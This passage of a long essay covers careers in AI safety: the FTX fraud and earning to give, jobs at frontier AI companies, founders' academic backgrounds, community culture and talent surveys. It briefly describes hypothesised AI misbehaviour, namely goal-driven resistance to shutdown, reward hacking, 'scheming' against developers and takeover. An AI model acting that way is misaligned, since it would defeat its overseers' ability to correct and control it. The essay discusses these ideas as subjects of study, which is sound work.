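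FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and all the Future Fund's staff resigned. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) that senior leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. AP (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, saying the evidence proved that he had reassured customers while transferring billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to hide it. The court also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported in *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) that he had applied for a presidential pardon days before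 the ruling.

The collapse also hurt people working on long-term risk. Some had left jobs or made plans because they expected FTX money that no longer existed. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, had to commission an investigation and reach a settlement with the bankrupt company, which took until December 2023.

The Strong Claim doesn't justify what Bankman-Fried did. Using customers' money was part of how he kept Alameda going, not a side effect of other work. Nor would a replacement have done the same harm, because he was running a company he had founded. In his account of corruption, MacAskill worried that donors might keep their earnings but overlooked the danger that they might harm other people to have more to give.

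There had been warnings about Bankman-Fried from a group of people who left Alameda in early 2018 after he refused to let them buy him out. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill says they described him as reckless, bad at managing conflict and inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. MacAskill still advised the foundation because Alameda had flourished after the group expected it to fail. The main investor in the dispute also kept some money in the firm, and some of the critics later traded on FTX.

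Commenters on his post were less forgiving. One quoted *Time* magazine's report that the departing staff had also accused Bankman-Fried of lying and misreporting numbers. Another pointed out that people who stayed close to FTX kept their access to its money, so their staying was poor evidence that they trusted Bankman-Fried. A third had estimated in November 2021 that customers faced a 10% yearly risk of losing their funds, but had been thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud.

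80,000 Hours (2023) then became more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, and now cites Bankman-Fried as a negative example. It tells readers to limit downsides before they seek upsides, puts more weight on character and good governance, and has toned down its language about maximising impact. In *Our mistakes*, the organisation says it deeply regrets featuring him and has changed how it vets such stories. Todd, speaking only for himself, wrote in *My updates after FTX* that the affair called for significant changes.

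Bankman-Fried's fraud shows that the danger is real, but one case can't show how common it is. A commenter on MacAskill's post claimed that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history, despite making up about a millionth of the world's population. That share comes largely from this one enormous fraud, and a useful comparison would also need to include the many people who have earned to give without breaking the law. The case also can't show whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy caused the fraud, as 80,000 Hours thinks plausible, or whether he would have committed it anyway. It is better evidence of the risk of relying on one source of donations, since a single collapse cut off funding for many projects at once.

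*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* suggests using the law as a rough limit on which jobs to take. That rule would have excluded the fraud at FTX, but it doesn't help people decide whether to work at AI companies, since those jobs are legal.

### Well-paid jobs at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, pay technical staff very well, usually partly in shares. Some employees plan to donate much of the money. Like the climate campaigner at the petrochemical company, these employees may be funding work against a danger that their employer increases.

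80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) answers "it's complicated". Most jobs at these companies, including sales, recruitment and communications as well as research on more powerful models, speed up the arrival of AI that could cause a catastrophe and so leave less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. It is much more positive about safety research, information security and work on safety policy, and ranks some of these jobs among the most valuable. Donations are an added benefit of those roles, but they may be the only justification for taking a sales job.

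The first argument for taking such a job in order to donate is the amount of money involved. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that staff at Anthropic, one of the leading companies, have pledged to donate shares and that the company matches these donations. As with Sophie's lucrative job, someone else in the role might donate far less. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee wrote that the good those resources could do was worth the conflict of interest.

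A donor might also believe that the company makes AI safer. If a responsible company leads the industry, it can develop safety practices for others to copy. Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy tied its AI development to safety measures, and 80,000 Hours says it apparently prompted similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argue that such changes make the company untrustworthy and that its founders have sped up AI development from the start. If they are right, employees cannot defend working there on the grounds that it makes AI safer.

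Replaceability is a poor justification for taking a harmful job, especially for people with rare skills. Someone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, they will do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit increases the total amount of work done. Economic estimates for very specialised posts likewise indicate that each entrant adds close to one whole job. MacAskill's condition that nobody is worse off than under the replacement is therefore hardest to meet for the people who could donate most, while people who are easier to replace, such as administrators, have less to give.

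A respondent to an anonymous survey quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one person makes little difference to AI capabilities. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only one part in 6,000 to capabilities work. The respondent was defending jobs that prepare people for later safety work, but a donor who earns money by working on capabilities could argue the same way. Suppose 3,000 people work on safety and the donor pays for two more. Safety work then grows by one part in 1,500, four times the donor's proportional addition to capabilities.

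The comparison reverses if the donor is as productive as ten average researchers. They then add one part in 600 to capabilities, or 2.5 times what their donations add to safety. All these numbers except the conference attendance are invented, and a given percentage of extra work may affect risk very differently in the two fields. 80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't rule it out.

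The stricter rule for harmful jobs also counts against the donor. Investors who lose money to a hedge fund have mostly accepted the risks of trading, but most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill haven't agreed to that risk. The employee doesn't intend a catastrophe, so the harm could count as a side effect. But faster progress is hardly a side effect, because the company pays most of its researchers to achieve it.

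High pay can also make it hard to leave. Employees often receive their shares over several years, and 80,000 Hours says some stay longer than they think they should, a problem known as "golden handcuffs". Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough savings to quit, and to have friends whose income doesn't depend on the company.

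The conflict of interest can extend to what the donors fund. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic employees share a social network, sources of information and a financial interest in the company, and that this may shape which AI safety projects get money. It presents this claim as a prediction to test. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a single effective altruism conference in San Francisco. But employees can disagree with their company, and some may fund its critics.

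It is also uncertain how much of the promised money will arrive. Critics complain that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate most of their wealth, have yet to follow through (Fortune, 2026). Employees could remove the temptation to keep their shares by giving them away irrevocably at the start. They would still have a reason to want the company to grow, because a higher share price would mean a larger donation.

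## The academic disciplines contributors came from

Biographies can show which subjects have led people into long-term risk work. Bostrom studied an unusually wide range of subjects. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, and a master's in philosophy and physics at Stockholm. He then wrote a master's thesis in London on computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how brains process information. He finished a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000 and became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

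He credits luck with much of what followed. In 80,000 Hours' 2013 interview *How to make a difference in research*, he recalled that the Oxford Martin School, which made the institute possible, was just starting up at the time. If the school's money had gone to Cambridge, the institute might never have existed.

The table below lists one founder or head from each of fourteen well-known organisations that do research, work on policy or test AI systems, roughly in order of founding. Bostrom's entry comes from his CV. The others come from general knowledge and leave out minor subjects.

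| Organisation | Main work | Founder or head | Subjects studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Early theory of AI risk | Eliezer Yudkowsky | No degree |
| Future of Humanity Institute (closed 2024) | Humanity's long-term prospects | Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, physics, computational neuroscience, logic |
| Future of Life Institute | Advocacy and grants | Max Tegmark | Economics, physics |
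| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University research | Stuart Russell | Physics, computer science |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy research | Allan Dafoe | Political science |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Policy research | Jason Matheny | Public health, economics |
| Institute for Law & AI | Legal research | Christoph Winter | Law |
| Alignment Research Center | Theoretical research | Paul Christiano | Mathematics, computer science |
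| Anthropic | AI company | Jared Kaplan | Theoretical physics |
| FAR.AI | Technical research | Adam Gleave | Computer science |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | Dan Hendrycks | Computer science |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | Kevin Esvelt | Biochemistry |
| METR | Tests of AI systems | Beth Barnes | Computer science |
| Apollo Research | Tests of AI systems | Marius Hobbhahn | Machine learning |

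Six of the fourteen contributors last studied computer science or its subfield machine learning. Four studied physics at some stage. These totals depend on which organisations are included, and with a few more policy institutes, computer scientists would no longer be the largest group. Yudkowsky had no degree, but he co-founded the organisation he worked for, so he didn't need an employer to hire him without one.

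### What each subject has contributed

Philosophers learn to separate questions that other people treat as one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom separated the question of how intelligent a machine is from the question of what goals it has. He argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, but that most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could therefore be dangerous without any ill will.

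Bostrom has also combined philosophy with physics. The Earth's survival for billions of years does not show that planet-destroying cosmic disasters are rare, because observers can only live on planets that have survived. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would have appeared early, before disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that such disasters strike a planet less than about once in a billion years.

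Physicists are also used to looking for simple laws that hold over a huge range of sizes. Kaplan and colleagues did this for AI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that a standard measure of prediction error fell along a smooth curve. With enough data and computing power, the error was roughly proportional to

N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Doubling N therefore cut the error by about 5%. Such curves help people forecast AI progress, which is useful for safety planning. They also gave companies a reason to build larger models, so it isn't obvious that this contribution reduced risk overall.

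The computer scientists' typical contribution has been to turn a general worry into a fault that someone can reproduce and measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives this role to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five research problems:

- Negative side effects: a system does damage while pursuing its task.
- Reward hacking: it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
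- Scalable oversight: people need to supervise work that is too long or too difficult for them to check in full.
- Safe exploration: a system has to learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous.
- Distributional shift: conditions in use differ from those in training.

Economists have contributed models of trade-offs. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed the benefits of faster growth against a chance of extinction. In his model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, they should accept very little risk, unless AI also makes their lives much longer.

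A person can use these tools without a degree in economics. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, none of them economists by profession, used game theory in *Racing to the Precipice* to study teams that compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know how far along the others are.

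Lawyers know which duties already bind people who act for someone else. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, including Winter, built on this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), proposing that developers design AI agents to refuse to break certain important laws, even when the person in charge orders them to. Political scientists study how institutions and states share power. In a 2019 chapter, Dafoe, Bostrom and Carrick Flynn considered what a good policy on machine superintelligence should achieve, including coordination on safety and a wide distribution of the benefits.

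Security studies has long dealt with states that distrust each other. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) examined how nuclear powers check compliance with their agreements. He concluded that checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, but only if governments prepare in advance, for example by developing ways to inspect specialised chips without exposing secrets. Physicists work on this problem too. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, lists a fellow named Naci who has a master's in physics and studies ways to verify AI agreements (*Advance your career in AI alignment & security*).

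Biologists can tell dangerous genetic sequences from ones that merely resemble them. Esvelt used that knowledge to help create SecureDNA, a free system that screens synthetic DNA orders.

### From independent writing to machine learning and policy

*Mind the Gap!* traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both worked mainly through argument, so the early field needed hardly any equipment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the subject. Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

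Language models gave researchers something they could experiment on quickly, whereas in biology or astrophysics a publishable result can take an entire six-year doctorate. But universities could not afford to build the best models, since training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the safety work therefore moved to AI companies and nonprofits, which needed people who could write code and run experiments.

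Policy work grew as governments became interested. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, after the field, which had essentially one donor, gained half a dozen public funders, including the British AI Security Institute and the US National Science Foundation. Governments need lawyers, economists and civil servants as well as engineers.

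The range had become wide by 2026, when applicants to MATS's summer programme could choose experimental research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, or computing infrastructure. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* added one track for biosecurity and another for people who want to found organisations or bring others into the field.

Engineering still matters more than mathematics for experimental work. In that track in summer 2026, machine-learning and software engineering made up 28% of an applicant's score, mathematics 7%, and general research skills half. A mathematician could therefore score well, but mostly through general research skills.

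Some fellowships deliberately recruit from other subjects. PIBBSS brings in natural and social scientists who study intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. The Center for AI Safety ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023, and one of its fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, later wrote about where the field's boundaries should lie.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) prefer a simple definition under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They note that many researchers instead talk as if the field were mainly about future catastrophes. Under the simple definition, a sociologist who studies biased hiring software would count as an AI safety researcher. Which disciplines make up the field therefore depends on which problems it includes.

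### The missing denominator

Precise counts by subject are scarce. *Applying to MATS* says that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies, and that machine learning experience is helpful but not required. It doesn't say how many come from each field. MATS has also analysed its applicants by level of education, but not by subject.

Shazeda Ahmed, who led a study of the field while at Princeton, gave a similar list in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast. Her team noticed people from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. This impression came from a study that began with recipients of FTX Future Fund money, so it may reflect the fund's choices as much as the makeup of the field.

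Even an exact count of contributors would leave out the people who tried and failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field attracts many physicists and few political scientists:

| | Physicists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to enter | 1,000 | 100 |
| Succeeded | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate | 2% | 10% |

A subject's overrepresentation is its share of the people who succeeded divided by its share of those who tried, and a ratio below 1 means that people from that subject did worse than average. If physicists were 91% of those who tried and 67% of those who succeeded, and political scientists were the rest, the ratio for physicists would be 0.73. A political scientist would have been five times as likely to succeed as a physicist, even though a list of successful people would contain twice as many physicists.

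This is the same kind of mistake as taking comfort from the Earth's survival. In both cases, we don't see the failures, so what remains looks more reassuring than it should.

Even the success rates would not show how much a physics degree helps, because people who choose physics tend to be good at mathematics before they start and might have done equally well with another degree. Measuring the degree's effect would require comparing people of similar ability who studied different subjects. That comparison would be useful to students who are still choosing a degree, but not to those who already have one in physics.

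The biographies still show that a background in law, biology or physics doesn't rule a person out, and the contributions show what someone with that background might work on. Newcomers will probably learn more by checking whether they enjoy that kind of work and are good at it than by counting how many contributors studied each subject.

### Specialising, changing subject and taking a doctorate

In his 2013 interview, Bostrom warned people choosing a research topic that a doctoral thesis can pigeonhole its author, because it is easier to write another article on a familiar topic. The thesis also takes about four years of its author's intellectual prime. On the other hand, few people will ever read it, and researchers who decide that their topic isn't very useful can change focus after the doctorate. Bostrom urged them to do so, though he thought moving to a different department was harder.

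The interviewers also asked about "T-shaped" generalists, who know one subject deeply and many others less well. Bostrom thought that breadth probably makes people more productive and creative in the long run. It can slow their careers in the short run, since young academics may have a better chance of a permanent post if they concentrate on something fashionable. He compromised by looking for topics that philosophers would accept and that also mattered outside philosophy. One was anthropic reasoning, which deals with evidence that people could have only if they existed to observe it, such as the Earth's survival.

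He saw more of this kind of freedom in philosophy and interdisciplinary fields than in the sciences, where researchers often agree on the big problems and a newcomer mainly speeds up work on them. His one piece of advice to students was to consider studying which questions matter most, because that was still so uncertain. If they didn't do that, they could choose projects that would be useful however things turned out.

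This is advice about academic careers from someone who had a very successful one. The penalty for breadth comes mostly from university hiring, so it should matter less now that companies, nonprofits and governments do much of the work. But these employers also have reasons to want specialists. A company that needs someone to train a large model, for example, will want more than a broad interest in the subject.

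A doctorate is not always necessary. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied, according to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. Most respondents were working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend.

People whose careers were going well may have been more likely to reply. Many participants are also still students. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48% of that winter's 63 participants were studying for a degree, so some people without a doctorate in such a survey may later get one. The figures show that people can start research without a PhD, but don't establish whether they can have a whole career that way.

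It is unclear whether competition from people with doctorates is still growing. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20% in the sixth cohort (about 240 people) to 28% in the ninth (about 360). The figure for the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, is only 8%, but the shares given for that cohort add up to just 75%, so the drop may come from missing data.

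In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS also looked at whether level of education, among other application details, predicted how highly mentors later rated a fellow. None of the details was a strong predictor in all three cohorts studied, which had 55 to 67 fellows each. This is weak evidence against treating a PhD as essential, but all the fellows had already been accepted, and those without a doctorate may have needed other strengths to get in.

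Another argument against a doctorate is the lost income. Transformer puts the average stipend for a computer science PhD at roughly a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI. The time a PhD takes matters even more to people who expect very powerful AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects it within two years would think there is no time to stand around writing papers. A student with that forecast is unlikely to start a six-year degree. Someone who expects progress to take decades, or who wants to run a university research group, has much more reason to do so.

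### A close-knit community and its methods

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that this community also affects who enters the field. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

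In Ahmed's account, people discover blogs about AI risk, then read a small set of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and works by MacAskill and Toby Ord. They may join a student group, take career advice from people who share the same ideas, and start posting on the forums. Others quickly build on these posts, usually without peer review. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can spread the same concerns and methods.

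This could discourage people who would bring different skills. A sociologist or an experienced safety engineer may never come across these books, or may dislike the style of argument. But the study describes how a community works and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many such people stayed away. Many academic subjects also have favourite books, prizes and networks of friends. Ahmed is a critic of the field, and in the interview she described as speculative much of the fear about AI killing everyone.

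Transformer's article contains more direct evidence that acquaintance matters. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a small team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said non-academic researchers had told him they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

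Personal contacts may also matter in programme admissions. An analysis by MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other types of reference did, but were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings. This is consistent with insiders having an advantage, though people with such references may also have relevant experience, which is a good reason to select them.

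Isolation from other disciplines also harms the research itself. Specialists in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to AI safety sometimes rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to studies of language in apes some fifty years ago. They say researchers who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour, and people who worry about AI may do the same with scheming. Transformer, whose article criticises this research, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research in question, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

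Researchers defend their publishing habits mainly by citing speed. Hobbhahn points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time more advanced models have come out. Peer review in computer science also works badly, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish early, but researchers can still ask outsiders to check the work afterwards.

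*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules to that effect. It agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' description but criticizes them for setting no minimum standards for research. Its code would require researchers to publish their materials, document their work and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then challenge a claim without having to know or trust the people who made it.

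*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists about how they expected advanced AI to turn out. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is an AI system taking over, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion across the field, but their answers show that members of a close community can still disagree.

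The central worry predates this community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. That was four decades before Yudkowsky's institute and half a century before effective altruism. Wiener's warning doesn't show that the worry is correct, but it makes the worry harder to explain as a product of one social circle.

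Academic training may also limit which methods people take seriously. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gathered the views of experts on research with human participants across AI safety and AI ethics, which has traditionally focused on present harms such as discrimination. Experts in different disciplines agreed that the field needs more evidence about AI's effects on people, but disagreed about which methods produce good evidence. Technical researchers were more likely to undervalue studies of people and collaborated less often across disciplines, partly because they were unfamiliar with the methods. A psychologist who joins a technical team may therefore bring a skill it lacks but have to persuade colleagues that the results count as evidence.

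## What surveys say about who works in the field and what it lacks

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents work on AI safety (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 do technical research and 500 do other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. Its author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to almost half in three years.

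These figures are rough. The author listed 119 organisations and guessed the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and research output. A commenter noticed that the technical list included one organisation twice, but larger errors probably make the count too low. The count leaves out people who spend only some of their time on safety, and another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's team was bigger than the author had assumed. A third pointed out that each new edition had raised the estimates for earlier years, which suggests that the true number of technical workers might be 50 to 100% higher than the latest figure. If so, there would be 900 to 1,200 technical workers and at most about 1,700 people in total, fewer than the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours estimates.

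The growth rate is less reliable than the total. In the author's model, the technical workforce grew by 21% a year, but the model assumes that every organisation has been its present size since the year it was founded. DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

### How people entered

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran the most detailed survey so far of how people came to long-term risk work. It asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied (90%), a high rate for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours, though respondents were paid $200. With so few refusals, the main source of bias is who was invited. The advisers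 could only recommend people they knew, and some of them worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

Open Philanthropy found that respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% had heard of them by 18. Another person played some part in 36% of these first contacts, but nobody introduced more than two respondents. Respondents typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years later.

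Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Demographics*, a larger survey of the effective altruism movement in the same year, found that people first got involved at a median age of 24. People can get involved years after they first hear of an idea, so the gap between the two surveys doesn't show that the people Open Philanthropy chose had started younger.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports what respondents thought had most increased the good they could do. On one measure, organisations received about 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people 30%, books and other writings 15%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10%. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute scored well, as did the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55% of the credit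 given to groups.

Joining a student group or talking to people in the field seems worth a try for a newcomer. But respondents are poor judges of what they would have done without a group, and capable students at Oxford may have found the field anyway. Rose also warns that the survey mostly records success stories. When it asked respondents for the best age at which they personally could have heard these ideas, the average answer was 16, but the survey didn't include people who heard them at that age and lost interest.

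Smaller surveys give some idea of the obstacles people face. In early 2021 AI Safety Support asked people interested in the field what would help them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that academics tended to want reading lists and project ideas, while people in industry wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. One organiser recalled in a comment that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed.

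People with long careers elsewhere can still find the field hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with people who had worked in technology, policy, law and other professions for an average of 15 years. Thirteen of them called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

Many machine-learning researchers who could contribute know little about AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 (10%) replied. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's argument about why AI systems might resist being switched off. (The abstract gives the proportion who had heard of it as 21%, which conflicts with the 37%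 who knew at least a little about it.) Ignorance may be more common among machine-learning researchers in general, because about 9% of respondents already worked on AI safety and people with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to reply.

### The price of losing a colleague

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 employers in the effective altruism movement, and ten of them were looking for generalist researchers (*What skills are effective altruist organisations missing?*, 2017). Its next two surveys were more ambitious and more controversial. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) drew on 38 replies, mostly from leaders of organisations in the movement, a response rate of 86%. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) drew on 37 replies, from about two thirds of the people approached.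 Both samples included groups that work on existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some that work on global health or animal welfare.

Both surveys asked leaders to imagine that neither they nor anyone else could employ a typical recent hire for three years, and to say how much money their organisation would need today to make up for the loss.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
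|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, middle 80% of answers | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, middle 80% of answers | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each version. Senior hires were typically chief executives and directors, while junior hires included research assistants, events organisers and web developers. 80,000 Hours thought the figures suggested that most of these staff were doing much more good in their jobs than they could by donating, unless they had outstanding earning ability.

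These figures are open to objection because the question was hypothetical, most people answered it quickly, and some had read the previous year's results. Another hypothetical question in the 2018 survey drew odd answers. It asked how long a delay leaders would accept to get two people like their last good hire instead of one. Three said six months, which implies that a hire loses value at a rate of 300% a year. In May 2019, 80,000 Hours itself said the precise figures weren't a reliable guide for jobseekers, funders or employers.

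The leaders were also valuing someone they had already selected and trained. Their next hire might be much less useful, especially at first, and might take up a lot of a manager's time. Readers pointed out that these organisations were hiring slowly and turning away applicants who looked qualified. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) acknowledges both points, though it puts recruitment over the previous year at roughly 30 to 50 people, more than readers might have supposed.

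In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked the respondents why organisations that valued a junior employee at hundreds of thousands of dollars, but couldn't find one, didn't offer more money. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would bring in only about 10% more hires but increase total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need a rise too. Others mentioned institutional limits on pay, resentment among colleagues, and donors who dislike high salaries. A few thought that money wouldn't help at all, because hardly anybody had the right skills.

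Organisations can pay modest salaries even when their leaders say they value new hires highly. Pay rises that added 30% to a $1 million budget would cost $300,000 a year. If they attracted one extra junior employee, the cost would be more than three times what the median leader in 2017 thought such a person was worth (about $83,000 a year). For a senior hire, valued at about $333,000 a year, the organisation would roughly break even.

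The survey can still help someone who has a job offer, because for many people the comparison doesn't depend on exact figures. The ordinary earner in the earlier calculation gives $8,000 a year, or $24,000 over three years. The 2018 median for a junior hire is almost 19 times that, so taking the job would be better even if the leaders overstated its value tenfold. For someone who gives $100,000 a year, or $300,000 over three years, donating is better if the job's true value is less than two thirds of the stated value. The figures provide little information about either route for people without an offer.

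### Which skills employers wanted

Both surveys also asked which kinds of talent would be most needed over the next five years. Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey in 2018 most often chose operations, the work of running an organisation, such as recruitment, budgets, offices and events. Twenty chose it for their own organisation and 21 for the movement as a whole. Management came second and generalist research third. Philosophers came last, because the movement already had so many.

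80,000 Hours thought the results had changed little from the year before, but demand for some individual skills had changed a lot. Operations received 23 votes across the two questions in 2017 and 41 in 2018. Web developers were in considerable demand in 2016, but in 2018 no respondent thought the movement as a whole needed more of them. These swings are a good reason not to start several years of training only because a skill is near the top of one year's list.

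The survey is also a limited measure of the need for government and policy experts, because many of them would work in governments, which it didn't cover. Only seven respondents wanted more of these experts for their own organisation, but 23 thought the movement needed them, the highest number for any skill.

On a scale from 0 to 4, leaders rated how much a shortage of people held them back at 2.8 on average, and a shortage of money at 1.5. But a low score for money doesn't imply a high one for people. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, a correction 80,000 Hours issued in April 2019, points out that an organisation may have enough of both and still be unable to grow, because it lacks managers or doesn't know what to do next.

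MATS later looked more closely at technical AI safety. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, it carried out 31 anonymous interviews in early 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop new ideas and link theory to experiments. Paul Christiano is one of the examples.
- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment accordingly.
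- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating.

Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because the teams had a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. The founder was usually a Connector pursuing their own idea, so there was little demand for a second one. As organisations approached about 20 staff, they began to need Amplifiers to manage everyone else. Academics valued Connectors more than the companies did.

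A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious limitation, because a new research direction may need a new organisation, which doesn't exist yet and so can't be interviewed. MATS said it had deliberately avoided saying much about the need for founders.

A member of an Anthropic research team disagreed about Iterators and said the most important person their team was trying to hire was a manager. MATS replied that each manager makes room for another five to ten researchers. An organisation can therefore need a manager most urgently but still need more researchers than managers overall.

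### Shortages in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, the lack of experienced people had become the main complaint. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that plenty of talented juniors were arriving but few people could supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors well, so organisations preferred to hire people who needed little supervision. This left many promising juniors without a way into the field.

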